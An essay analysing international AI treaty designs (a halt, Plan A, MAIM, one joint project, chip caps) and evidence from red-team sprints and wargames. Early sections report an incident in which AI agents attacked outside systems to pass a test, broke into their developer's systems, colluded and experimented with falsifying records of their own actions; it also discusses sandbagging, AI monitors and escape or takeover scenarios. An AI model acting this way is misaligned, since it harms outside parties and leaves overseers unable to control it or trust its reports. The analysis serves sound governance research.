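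Any treaty that relies on developers' reports has a problem if developers don't know what their AI systems are doing. If the MIRI draft had been in force and China had asked on 13 July whether an American company's agents were attacking outside systems, the United States would have had five days to answer. An honest reply on 18 July, based on what OpenAI's leaders knew, would have been wrong. Penalties for lying wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because OpenAI's leaders would have believed the reply was true.

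Outside investigators learned a great deal, but they depended on the company. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it disclosed any important removals, but also that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A treaty inspector with a legal right of entry would face less of that pressure. But the records were so long that the investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty.

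The incident was not a takeover, or an attempt at one. METR traced the attack mainly to the agents' efforts to pass a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, but the successful falsifications METR saw were small and easy to notice. Some agents refused to take part, and others got in each other's way. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the internal model's weights. Humans therefore kept control, although METR did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the account of that part comes only from OpenAI.

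The agents also ran without many of the usual protections. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. This is reassuring about products, but it is a problem for a treaty that judges models by their training compute, because the same weights can be much more dangerous in one setting than another. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so an inspector who tested one copy at a time would have underestimated them.

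### A halt or supervised development

Neither a halt like the MIRI draft nor supervised development like Plan A has a ready solution if a dangerous system already exists when the treaty starts, because both let existing models run. Supporters of a halt conclude that governments should stop development as early as possible, before anyone trains such a system. Plan A's supporters can reply that if governments are too late, they will need much better alignment research, which Plan A is designed to produce. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's supporters would also prepare to trade with an escaped AI instead of treating it purely as an enemy. The competing-AIs scenario suggests that such a trade could avert a war, but that humans could have to concede a lot if they wait until the AI has an army.

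The two approaches differ more over permitted systems. A halt keeps most of them near a level of capability that people already know, which limits how much they can surprise anyone. Plan A lets them become far more capable and relies mainly on control, which means ensuring that the systems couldn't do serious harm even if they tried. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. The argument for allowing more capable systems is that they would still be similar enough to today's for roughly the same alignment methods to work, and that supervisors would learn from each step up in capability.

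The July incident gives both sides some support. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, supervision can work when it is in use, though OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight. Competition may also push companies towards models whose reasoning people can't read, like OpenBrain's in the scenario, and Plan A would remove much of that pressure. But in the July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately quickly began helping one another. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 do the same even though their countries are hostile to each other. Plan A's watchers would have to be much harder to win over, and its designers could test this by planting deliberately misaligned systems among them.

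A halt also protects better against a takeover by AI systems that run the treaty, at least if people do the inspecting and governments don't come to depend on AI advice. Plan A's supporters answer that people are dangerous too. After the planned handover, an aligned AI could refuse a leader who ordered a nuclear launch during a coup.

According to Alexander, each country might first give its AI systems its own values, or leave that to companies and individuals. The systems would then settle any conflicts by bargaining among themselves in ways that people couldn't follow. The scenario's secret agreement came from the same kind of bargaining, between systems that were not all aligned. Before the handover, each government in Plan A would therefore need evidence that every system involved in the bargaining was aligned, without relying on the word of the others.

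## What red teams and simulation games have found

In the tests described so far, one analyst has to think for every party. In red-team exercises, outsiders attack a plan, while simulation games test how players behave in the roles of presidents and chief executives. These exercises have produced some good objections and revealed a few patterns of behaviour that should worry anyone drafting a treaty, but they haven't shown how often an agreement would fail.

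### A sprint to find holes in *A Narrow Path*

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research held a short research competition to red-team the first phase of ControlAI's own plan, six policies meant to stop anyone building ASI for twenty years. Two entries are written critiques that don't depend on a particular date for AGI, so they test the plan's wording and politics more than its timing.

Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed each of the six policies, according to the abstract that Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound limits on AI capabilities, an unfair licensing system, too few incentives for states to sign, and no preparation for rare, extreme events. Giftson's proposed remedies include oversight that begins in the chip factory and a moratorium on all general AI until people have better tools for analysing it, but Giftson concedes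 that even these wouldn't guarantee twenty years without ASI. The moratorium would also ban more than the original plan, which would presumably give states even less reason to sign.

A reviewer for the sprint called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about missing incentives and the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. The comment doesn't commit ControlAI to any change.

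### Local officials and the treaty in China

The other critic asked how the plan would work in China, after living there during the government's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". They could shut down a training run, prosecute the people responsible, or dissolve a company and auction its assets. The critic argues that regulators in a one-party state don't have this independence, and that local government would weaken enforcement further:

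1. The central government signs the treaty, but local officials do much of the daily work of enforcing it.
2. Local officials get ahead by delivering growth, investment and prestige, and many have informal deals with local businesses.
3. A successful AI company brings all of these, so officials benefit from protecting it.
4. Regulators are too exposed to political pressure to overrule them reliably.
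5. Beijing could therefore sign in good faith and still fail to keep its side of the agreement, perhaps without knowing it.

The main evidence comes from the anti-pollution campaign, in which officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling air-quality monitors and delaying enforcement. The critic expects something similar with AI, because poorer regions already have favoured companies and computing centres of their own. In the critic's scenario, a laboratory becomes its region's favoured company, and local officials help it adjust its safety assessments, filter the information regulators receive and delay inspections. The plan also needs cloud providers to identify customers and chipmakers to build in shutdown mechanisms, and these companies could receive the same protection.

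The pollution example also suggests a remedy, since enforcement improved once Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local government. AI may be easier to police than smog because there are far fewer large data centres than factories. But a country has many local governments, and a dangerous project may need only one to shelter it. As an illustration, if each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments had an independent 2% chance of sheltering such a project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 47%. If central inspectors stopped four out of five of these projects, the chance that at least one survived would still be about 12%.

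The same problem could affect the MIRI draft, even though it would put foreign inspectors inside the declared data centres. Before the inspections, local officials would probably do much of the work of finding the chip clusters that the draft covers, and some might prefer not to find them all. A tester should treat local government as a separate player, and not only in China, since American states and towns also compete for data centres.

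The critic's evidence shows both a weakness and a strength of national regulators. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation. The regulators were clearly not independent, but they could stop one of the country's most powerful companies almost overnight when the leadership wanted them to. They might enforce a treaty just as forcefully if the leadership cared about it, so the leadership's commitment may matter more than the regulators' independence.

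Companies might also get around the rules without official help. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models, each under the compute threshold, and then merges them into a far more capable system. Nobody can be sure that merging would work so well, but a rule that counts each training run separately would allow the attempt. Drafters could close the gap by counting the total compute used to train all the parts of a finished system.

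The critic worries most about the national leadership itself. While China depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to them by breaking a treaty. Once it makes enough good chips at home, it has less to lose, and the United States is already in roughly that position. ControlAI could reply that the plan's second phase deals with states that defect, but the critic thinks that is too late. The critic would offer members benefits from the start, such as access to advanced chips, a prominent role in joint research and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. Members that left would face sanctions or trade restrictions.

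The critic still hasn't given up on a deal with China. The United States and its AI companies may be the bigger obstacle for now, and China's civil nuclear industry offers a model for enforcement. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries but work alongside international inspectors, and by most accounts the system works. An AI treaty could likewise require regulators to be competent and open to foreign checks rather than independent. It could also make local monitoring more acceptable by calling it technical assistance and providing equipment and training.

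This is one person's reasoning from other industries, and no Chinese official has tested it by playing a role in a simulation game. It shows that *A Narrow Path* depends on a kind of regulator that China, one of the treaty's two most important members, doesn't have, but it doesn't show that local protection would defeat the treaty.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

There is more evidence about how people behave in a race to AGI, most of it from a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. The game began as free-form role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) covers more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 players. Players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided the outcomes. International agreements came up in some of the games, but the games varied so much that the designers struggled to identify patterns.

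A later version of the game has firmer rules. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of this version, which three of the group facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide up their research effort. They choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice.

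In the game, AI advances through four levels, the highest roughly equivalent to AGI. The designers deliberately made progress faster than they expected it to be, and later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

Few of the games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In other games, the two governments started negotiating only when AGI was close, and they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games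 produced an agreement or how many agreements were broken, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although one might have expected these players to be unusually cautious. Many already knew about AI risk, and the five largest games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about it is common.

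The games suggest several questions that someone could put to any draft treaty:

| What happened in the games | What to ask of a draft |
|---|---|
| Teams promised to stop dangerous research and continued in secret | Can inspectors detect the research itself, or only large training runs? |
| A new American president abandoned the previous one's strategy | Which commitments survive a change of government? |
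| Spies stole AI secrets, often late in the game | What must the parties do after a theft? |
| Companies promoted safety to governments and neglected it themselves | Who outside the company can stop a deployment? |
| The side that was losing the race attacked the leader | What protects the loser if the leader succeeds? |

The last question is probably the most useful to come out of the games. A government that was about to lose often attacked even when its rival had taken safety seriously, because it feared living under the winner's values forever. The facilitators came to think that guaranteeing each side's autonomy in advance was essential whenever one AI system was likely to dominate. A treaty that covers only AI safety would not address this fear, since even a perfectly safe AI can look like a reason for war if it obeys an enemy.

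Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce. If China promised to let Western countries build their own AGI and then built it first, those countries would need a way to hold China to its promise once it was far stronger than they were. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building technical measures into the AI systems to make the agreement binding. But each side would then have to let the other examine its most sensitive national security project, which would require unprecedented cooperation.

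The facilitators also found that games went better when players paused development before AGI, when governments coordinated, and when they had spent years building trust and verification. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group willing to pause might have done well anyway, and the facilitators, who helped decide what happened after each choice, may already have thought pausing was wise. Even when everyone kept a treaty, the game usually ended with a dice roll to decide whether the AI was safe.

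### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises explore how one government would respond to a crisis. Players meet as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and recommend what the United States should do. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Each scenario is meant to be both an immediate emergency and a sign of where AI is heading, according to the report on the *Two Moonshots* scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

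Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so they averaged about 13 or 14 players. The individual reports draw on fewer games. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, and Shenk and colleagues cover the ten pandemic exercises.

The exercises can show what senior American officials might overlook in a crisis, or what they would want from an agreement. They are less useful for testing whether an agreement would hold, because the players all advise the same government. If they recommend offering China a treaty, no player has to decide whether China would sign it or whether it would cheat.

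### Missing roles

A game can reveal only the problems that its roles and rules allow. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and its company usually behaved almost as a single actor, and players tended to portray China as consistent and fairly careful about safety. Most of the games took place in Britain, other European countries or the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so there is little reason to trust their portrayals of the Chinese government. The game has no team of provincial officials, so it could not have exposed the weakness that the critic of *A Narrow Path* found.

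The four standard teams also leave out the staff of a treaty body. The designers tried extra roles in the early free-form games, but found that players without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had little effect. That is a sensible reason to omit such roles from a game about a race, but in a game about a treaty, a director who can pause training runs or an inspector who can be bribed might change the outcome.

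Players also often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to take control of the future. The facilitators suspect this may partly reflect a failure of imagination, and point out that the East India Company once became extraordinarily powerful. Anyone who wants to test a seizure of power would probably have to secretly give a player that goal instead of waiting for someone to think of it.

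### The effect of the rules

A game's rules can also produce the behaviour that players seem to choose. Suppose four parties sign a treaty and the facilitator privately asks each one whether it will cheat. If each has a 25% chance of saying yes, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. This makes cheating look easier than it is, because a player only has to say yes, while cheating on a large scale in reality means recruiting engineers, hiding a building and keeping many people quiet for years. A facilitator can make cheating harder if the teams have invested in verification.

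Some of the last-minute defections, and part of the refusal to delay, could also arise because teams know the game is about to end. A real government that delays deployment can still deploy next year, and one that breaks a promise has to deal with its neighbours afterwards. A team in the final turn has a victory condition to meet and no later turns to consider. The games would be worth repeating with a hidden finishing time, or with a rule that play might continue for several more turns.

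The games compress time, which makes some agreements too hard to reach and others too easy. The facilitators say good outcomes need years of trust, but their 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Players have to get through several two-year turns in that time, so two governments might have a few minutes to build a relationship that would take real diplomats a decade. Other agreements are too easy because players don't have to wait for a parliament to ratify them.

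The lack of real stakes could also make players either more or less aggressive than real leaders. Nobody in the room will die if a war starts, and players may prefer a dramatic ending to a cautious one. But they also have no voters or generals to satisfy, which makes compromise easier. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames tend to escalate because they hide the human cost of conflict. Intelligence Rising reduces military strength to a number, so if Emery is right, it may produce too many attacks.

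### What a game can show

Some evidence supports role-play. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people had to predict the decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted were much more accurate. However, the researchers could check those predictions against what the parties had actually done, which nobody can do for an AGI treaty.

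Even a strange or badly balanced game can be worth running, because a single game may be enough to reveal a missing clause. If a player finds that the text lets a member withdraw and keep its AI chips, anyone can confirm the gap by reading the treaty, however unusual the player was. But if nobody gets around a clause in forty games, that may be only because nobody thought of the right trick.

A treaty's failure rate is much harder to estimate from games. Suppose five games had a treaty and it broke in all five. Even if the games were realistic and independent, a treaty that held 45% of the time would produce that result about one time in twenty. The games aren't independent, because the same three people designed and ran Intelligence Rising, regularly compared notes and then wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on their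 memories.

More games would reduce the effect of luck, but they wouldn't show how likely each scenario is, because the designer chooses the takeoff speed before play begins. If a treaty failed in eight out of ten games with a fast takeoff and one out of ten with a slow one, its overall chance of failure would depend on how likely a fast takeoff is. The treaty would fail 17% of the time if the chance of a fast takeoff were 10%, and 59% of the time if it were 70%.

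Organisers could learn more by comparing two versions of a treaty. They could give players the actual text, include a treaty director and some local officials, and randomly assign some groups a version with an extra clause. Many of the game's distortions would affect both versions, so the difference between their failure rates would be more informative than either rate alone. Organisers would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 60% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 80 games is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in almost four years, but it is achievable. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has already run hundreds of simulations.

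## When protection against one danger increases another

If a single vote can shut down a laboratory, the laboratory is easier to stop but also easier to blackmail. A cap on the number of chips makes the treaty's collapse less dangerous but each hidden chip more valuable. Testing all the main designs against the same futures shows where each one weakens protection against one danger to strengthen protection against another.

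Earlier tests covered a halt, Plan A and a single international project. The AI Futures Project lists two more rivals to Plan A. In one, countries limit how many AI chips they own or add each year, much as older treaties limited missiles. In the other, the United States regulates its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, and turns to a treaty later if other countries haven't done the same. A sixth design relies on threats and needs no agreement.

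### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set it out in 2025. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that got far enough ahead in AI could dominate its rivals.
2. Its rivals would sabotage its AI projects before that happened, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres.
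3. They could probably succeed, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to defend.
4. Every state knows this, so none makes a dash for ASI.

The three want to make this balance safer with clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency to prevent strikes by mistake.

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another facility in Bahrain. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) calls this the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. We can't infer from it whether anyone would bomb American or Chinese data centres to stop a training run, because Iran was retaliating in a war about other things and the sites were in countries without nuclear weapons.

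Sabotage might also delay AI development only briefly. In Plan A's scenario, the world's stock of AI chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. If a country's stock grew at that rate and it lost 90% of its chips, it would be back to its old total in about five months, provided the factories kept delivering. From 2034 the stock at most doubles each year, so the same recovery would take eleven months or more. The government could also give all the surviving chips to its best project. If that project had been using a tenth of the country's chips, it would have as many after the attack as before. An attacker would have to hit the chip factories too to cause a longer delay.

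### Six designs in six futures

In the table below, a design is good if its rules give people a realistic chance of averting the danger, and poor if they don't or if they make the danger worse. In the early-arrival column, talks begin in late 2026 and AGI arrives in 2028. In the other columns, the design is already in force. An asterisk marks a judgement based only on argument. The other judgements also draw on history, a published model or estimate, or something a government has done.

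| Design | Early arrival | Fast takeoff | Covert project | Captured government | Captured treaty body | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | Poor: talks at arms-control speed would end too late | Mixed*: the ban slows it, but a veto can block inspections | Mixed: cheats have few chips but decades to use them | Poor*: leaders can use existing AI and know where opponents' chips are | Mixed*: it can harass companies but owns no advanced AI | Good*: most systems stay near familiar abilities |
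| Plan A | Poor: monitoring equipment alone needs a year or two | Mixed: the ceiling slows it, but a collapse frees far more chips | Good: cheats probably fall behind, if they hide few chips | Mixed*: open research exposes some abuses, but leaders get expert-level AI | Good*: states regulate their own companies | Mixed*: guards and AI monitors must contain stronger systems |
| One international project | Poor*: members must first agree on a laboratory and build it | Good*: with no rival, it can afford to stop | Mixed*: outsiders are far behind, but one theft could close the gap | Poor*: the host could seize the laboratory | Poor*: its head controls the only advanced AI | Mixed*: there is no race, but one flaw reaches every member |
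| Limits on chip stocks | Poor*: existing chips may be enough | Good: a tenfold cut may slow it about sixfold | Poor: hidden chips are a larger share of the total | Mixed*: surveillance has fewer chips, but the leader allocates them | Mixed*: it can starve companies of chips but sees little of their work | Mixed*: fewer copies run, but methods improve |
| Domestic regulation first | Mixed: one government can act quickly, but others carry on | Mixed*: no foreign veto, but no control over foreign companies | Poor*: no right to inspect anything abroad | Poor*: one government writes and waives the rules | Does not arise | Mixed*: safer at home until others catch up |
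| MAIM | Mixed: states already have the weapons | Poor*: the dash may end before rivals notice | Poor*: nobody can bomb a site they haven't found | Mixed*: rivals can threaten a dictator, who can threaten them | Does not arise | Poor*: bombs miss copies stored elsewhere |

Of the 34 judgements, 25 rest on argument alone, including every one about capture or AI takeover. No design is good against early arrival of AGI or a captured government. Counting the good results wouldn't identify the best design, because a single failure could be permanent.

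### One project leaves one thing to seize

A single project has no competitors, so its members can spend an extra year testing a model without losing the lead. But anyone who takes over the project gets the only advanced AI in the world.

Suppose five competing projects each have a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single project would have a 5% chance of losing control, but somebody might also seize it. Assume that a seizure is as bad as a loss of control, and that seizing one of five equal projects wouldn't give anyone control of the world. The single project is then safer if the chance of a seizure is below about 18.5%. If each project's chance of losing control is only 1%, that threshold falls to about 4%. Two people who agree about how likely a seizure is could therefore disagree about whether a single project is safer,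 because one of them thinks AI is much harder to control.

*A Narrow Path* and MAGIC would put the world's most advanced AI work in one place. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead suggests that countries it calls "bridge powers" pool their resources, as in the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. If they did this without a ban on other projects, anyone who seized their project would gain less than by seizing a single central one, but the race would have one more competitor.

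Plan A spreads development more widely. Scott Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A expects about ten companies, in three to six countries, to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. That would make a monopoly much harder to establish, but inspectors would have to check the systems of all ten companies.

### Monitoring that catches cheats can also catch critics

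Under Plan A, inspectors would attach monitoring devices called taps to the cables inside data centres to check that no one is secretly training a banned model. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that a government could use the same taps to read almost anything people do with AI, which in the scenario includes most of the economy and much of private life.

Plan A promises that some AI services will keep no record of what customers write. But according to the critic, it caps these services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the total. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic version of the promise, and the remaining 100 billion would offer none. The critic also points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop a state from leaving the deal, but nothing similar to stop one from breaking its promise of privacy.

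Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, fears the state more than the companies because he thinks governments enabled most of the horrors of the past. In his view, the verification system would detect a government that broke the deal but not one that abused its powers under it. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already see inside data centres and take control of a company under emergency laws. The verification system's taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now.

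The reply is right that the government already has these powers. But a company can fight a demand for its records in court, and the public may hear about it. A permanent tap makes spying easier and less noticeable, so a government might spy more. The claim that taps spread power is also stronger for taps on training than for taps on private conversations, which the public shouldn't see anyway.

Alexander compares the rules for chips to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and most people would never notice. He guesses that regulation of chipmaking would go from about average for an American industry to stricter than in 95% of them. This is a good answer to people who think that any register of chips leads to a police state, but a weaker one to the critic, who objects to people's writing being read.

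Lie detectors would show the same problem more clearly. The AI Futures Project would like researchers to develop reliable ones sooner, partly because a government could then ask an official whether the country was hiding a data centre. But secret police could also use them to ask people how they voted. The organisation accepts that there are downsides and wants the work done in the open so that no single government controls the technology. Even then, police forces around the world could still use it.

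Daniel Kokotajlo concedes that Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI services kept no records. If so, negotiators could raise the caps substantially. He also argues that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about what they did with it.

### Open research helps people outside the deal

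Ajeya Cotra bases her case for total research transparency on her experience helping METR assess the risks at leading AI companies. Her team had to justify each question in advance by connecting it to a specific risk, so it couldn't just ask a company how it trained its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

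Cotra argues that if companies published their research, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. Staff at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive, could point out a breach as it happened. It would also be much harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. She recognises that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead. She expects the world to end up with something weaker, based on outside auditors.

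When companies publish their research, hidden projects get it too. Tom Davidson describes another danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies would publish even the methods that the two governments then banned as too dangerous. The public record would contain a growing list of banned improvements, and a state that left the deal could use all of them at once.

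Davidson also worries that published research and a larger share of chips would put China in a much better position to win if the deal collapsed. He thinks a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a single global dictator. He still believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would like a version that does more to preserve the current balance of power.

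One compromise would be to show new methods to inspectors, rival companies and approved researchers immediately, and to everyone else two years later. If methods improved threefold each year, outsiders would need about nine times as much computing power to match a model that used the latest methods. But this would give the insiders some of the secret power that Cotra wants to eliminate. The methods may also leak. If 5,000 people could see a method, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak before publication would be 63%.

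### A power to switch off AI is a weapon

Inspectors can shut down a data centre they control, but chips often end up where nobody is watching them closely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes building an off-switch into the chip, using standard circuit components. Someone would still have to control the switch, and MAIM suggests letting the American government, or companies acting for it, track chips around the world and disable them remotely. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls this "an enormous transfer of power to one actor".

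Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes between two sorts of pause button. One lets its owner switch off the people it dislikes and exempt itself. The other shuts down everyone, including the owner. He thinks Plan A's threat of mutual chip destruction is closer to the second sort, which makes it much less useful to a bully.

It could still go wrong, because some countries would lose less than others. The critic of the AI Futures Project imagines that China comes to depend on AI chips less than the United States does. China could then gain by destroying everyone's chips, even if AI posed no danger. An unstable president might also trigger the destruction. If two governments each had a 1% chance per year of doing so for a bad reason, there would be about an 18% chance of it happening within ten years. Radar can show whether nuclear missiles are on their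 way, but governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree to tell whether an AI takeoff is happening.

Davidson fears the opposite, that nobody would order the chips destroyed when they should. Under nuclear deterrence, a country avoids destruction by holding back, but under Plan A, a country that found its rival cheating would have to destroy the rival's chips knowing that it would lose its own in return. He adds that the factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheating country would quickly rebuild, so the order might destroy most of both economies.

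China would have an extra reason to hesitate. It would have 20% of the working chips, and the United States would have 35%. The countries would also keep a reserve of older chips in storage, split roughly as they were before the deal, with 8% for China and 80% for the United States. If only the reserve survived, China's computing power would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese leader might decide that it was better to race.

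Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a breach. That would make the threat of bombing more believable, which would reduce the danger from a cheating state. But it would increase the danger from AI, because AI systems would control the bombs years before anyone had shown that those systems were safe to trust.

### The argument over Plan A

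Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of Plan A, thinks the plan assumes too readily that the United States and China will race. He expects AI's effects on domestic politics to frighten leaders in both countries into slowing down well before ASI arrives. A treaty would be sturdier if it built on existing domestic rules, while one imposed from the top could help leaders gain more power over their own countries.

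Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the two governments don't trust each other, and that officials would dismiss a plan that ignored this. Kokotajlo, however, has since moved closer to Ngo. He now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances. That reliance is consistent with the MIRI drafters' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in six months, because China could catch up quickly and then slow down once it had nobody to follow.

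Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He says they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He wants AI safety to come from a society in which private groups and governments check one another. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to do harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face bears somewhat on the risk of losing control, but little on the likelihood of a fast takeoff.

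Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A as written, but he thinks it deserves serious work. He says people who don't expect superintelligence soon are right to oppose the plan and should give that as their reason. If superintelligence is coming, he argues, then without collective control, businesses and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, until AI systems were in charge without having to fight anyone. He does not think the result would be the free society Naam describes. He complains that critics rarely offer another plan.

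This challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that Plan A is the right response, because someone could accept that doing nothing is dangerous and still prefer a milder plan. Krier's alternative is ordinary trial and error, with strict precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. That might be enough if AI improves gradually, but it would be a poor way to deal with a mistake that people couldn't recover from.

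Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably to back away from superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and that people who had spent years preparing to build it would be unlikely to listen. He does think that trying Plan A might produce evidence frightening enough to make leaders choose a halt. Plan A counters that a halt would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

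Many of these disputes turn on questions of fact that nobody can answer yet.

| Choice | Factual question | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or supervised development | Can people recognise good alignment work by AI systems they don't yet trust? | Soares doubts it; Plan A's authors think so, given enough time |
| One project or several | Is a loss of control likelier than a seizure of power? | MAGIC's authors focus on the race; Plan A's also fear a monopoly |
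| Limit chips or limit methods | Can monitors detect a breach, and a rival destroy the chips, within days? | Davidson doubts it; Plan A depends on it |
| Domestic rules or a treaty first | Would China slow down if the United States did? | Ngo is fairly hopeful; Mowshowitz expects distrust to prevail |
| Threats or an agreement | Can a state see a rival's dash for ASI in time to stop it? | MAIM's authors think it may; Davidson doubts it even with inspectors |
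| Strict or light controls on computing | Is ASI likely by about 2040? | Mowshowitz thinks so; Naam thinks diminishing returns make a takeoff improbable |

### Remedies, and what they leave

Dividing power among several bodies helps most with monitoring and shutdowns. Suppose reading a customer's conversations requires approval from a national court, the treaty body and a second member state. If each has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that all three are captured is one in a thousand. But if each takes two days to answer in turn, approval for an urgent search takes six days. During a takeoff in which research runs at fifty times its normal pace, about ten months' worth of research would happen in that time. A treaty could let inspectors stop the chips immediately but require them to get permission before reading anything.

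Divided powers also need a procedure for settling disagreements, which Plan A mostly lacks. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that alarms American regulators. The American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other on the telephone until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy without agreed steps between shouting and destruction. Kokotajlo answers that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this kind of bargaining, with all the research in the open, would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a default rule would be easy to add. For example, a disputed method could stay off limits for 90 days while a joint panel tested it.

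Expiry dates help with powers that people would regret making permanent, such as wiretaps, lie detectors or one laboratory's monopoly, but they are dangerous for the limits on AI itself, which could lapse as New START did. If members had to renew a training cap every five years, and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the cap would have only a 73% chance of lasting twenty years. It would be safer to let the intrusive powers lapse unless members renewed them, and to keep the training limits in force unless members voted to lift them. However, a government that has already captured the members could still renew any power it wanted.

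Under staged authority, officials get stronger powers only as evidence of danger grows. Buterin suggests that believers and sceptics agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Both sides could sign, because each expects to be proved right. Staging would greatly reduce the burden of strict controls if ASI never comes. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past several things they once called red lines. Staging also does little in a fast takeoff, because disaster might follow the trigger within days.

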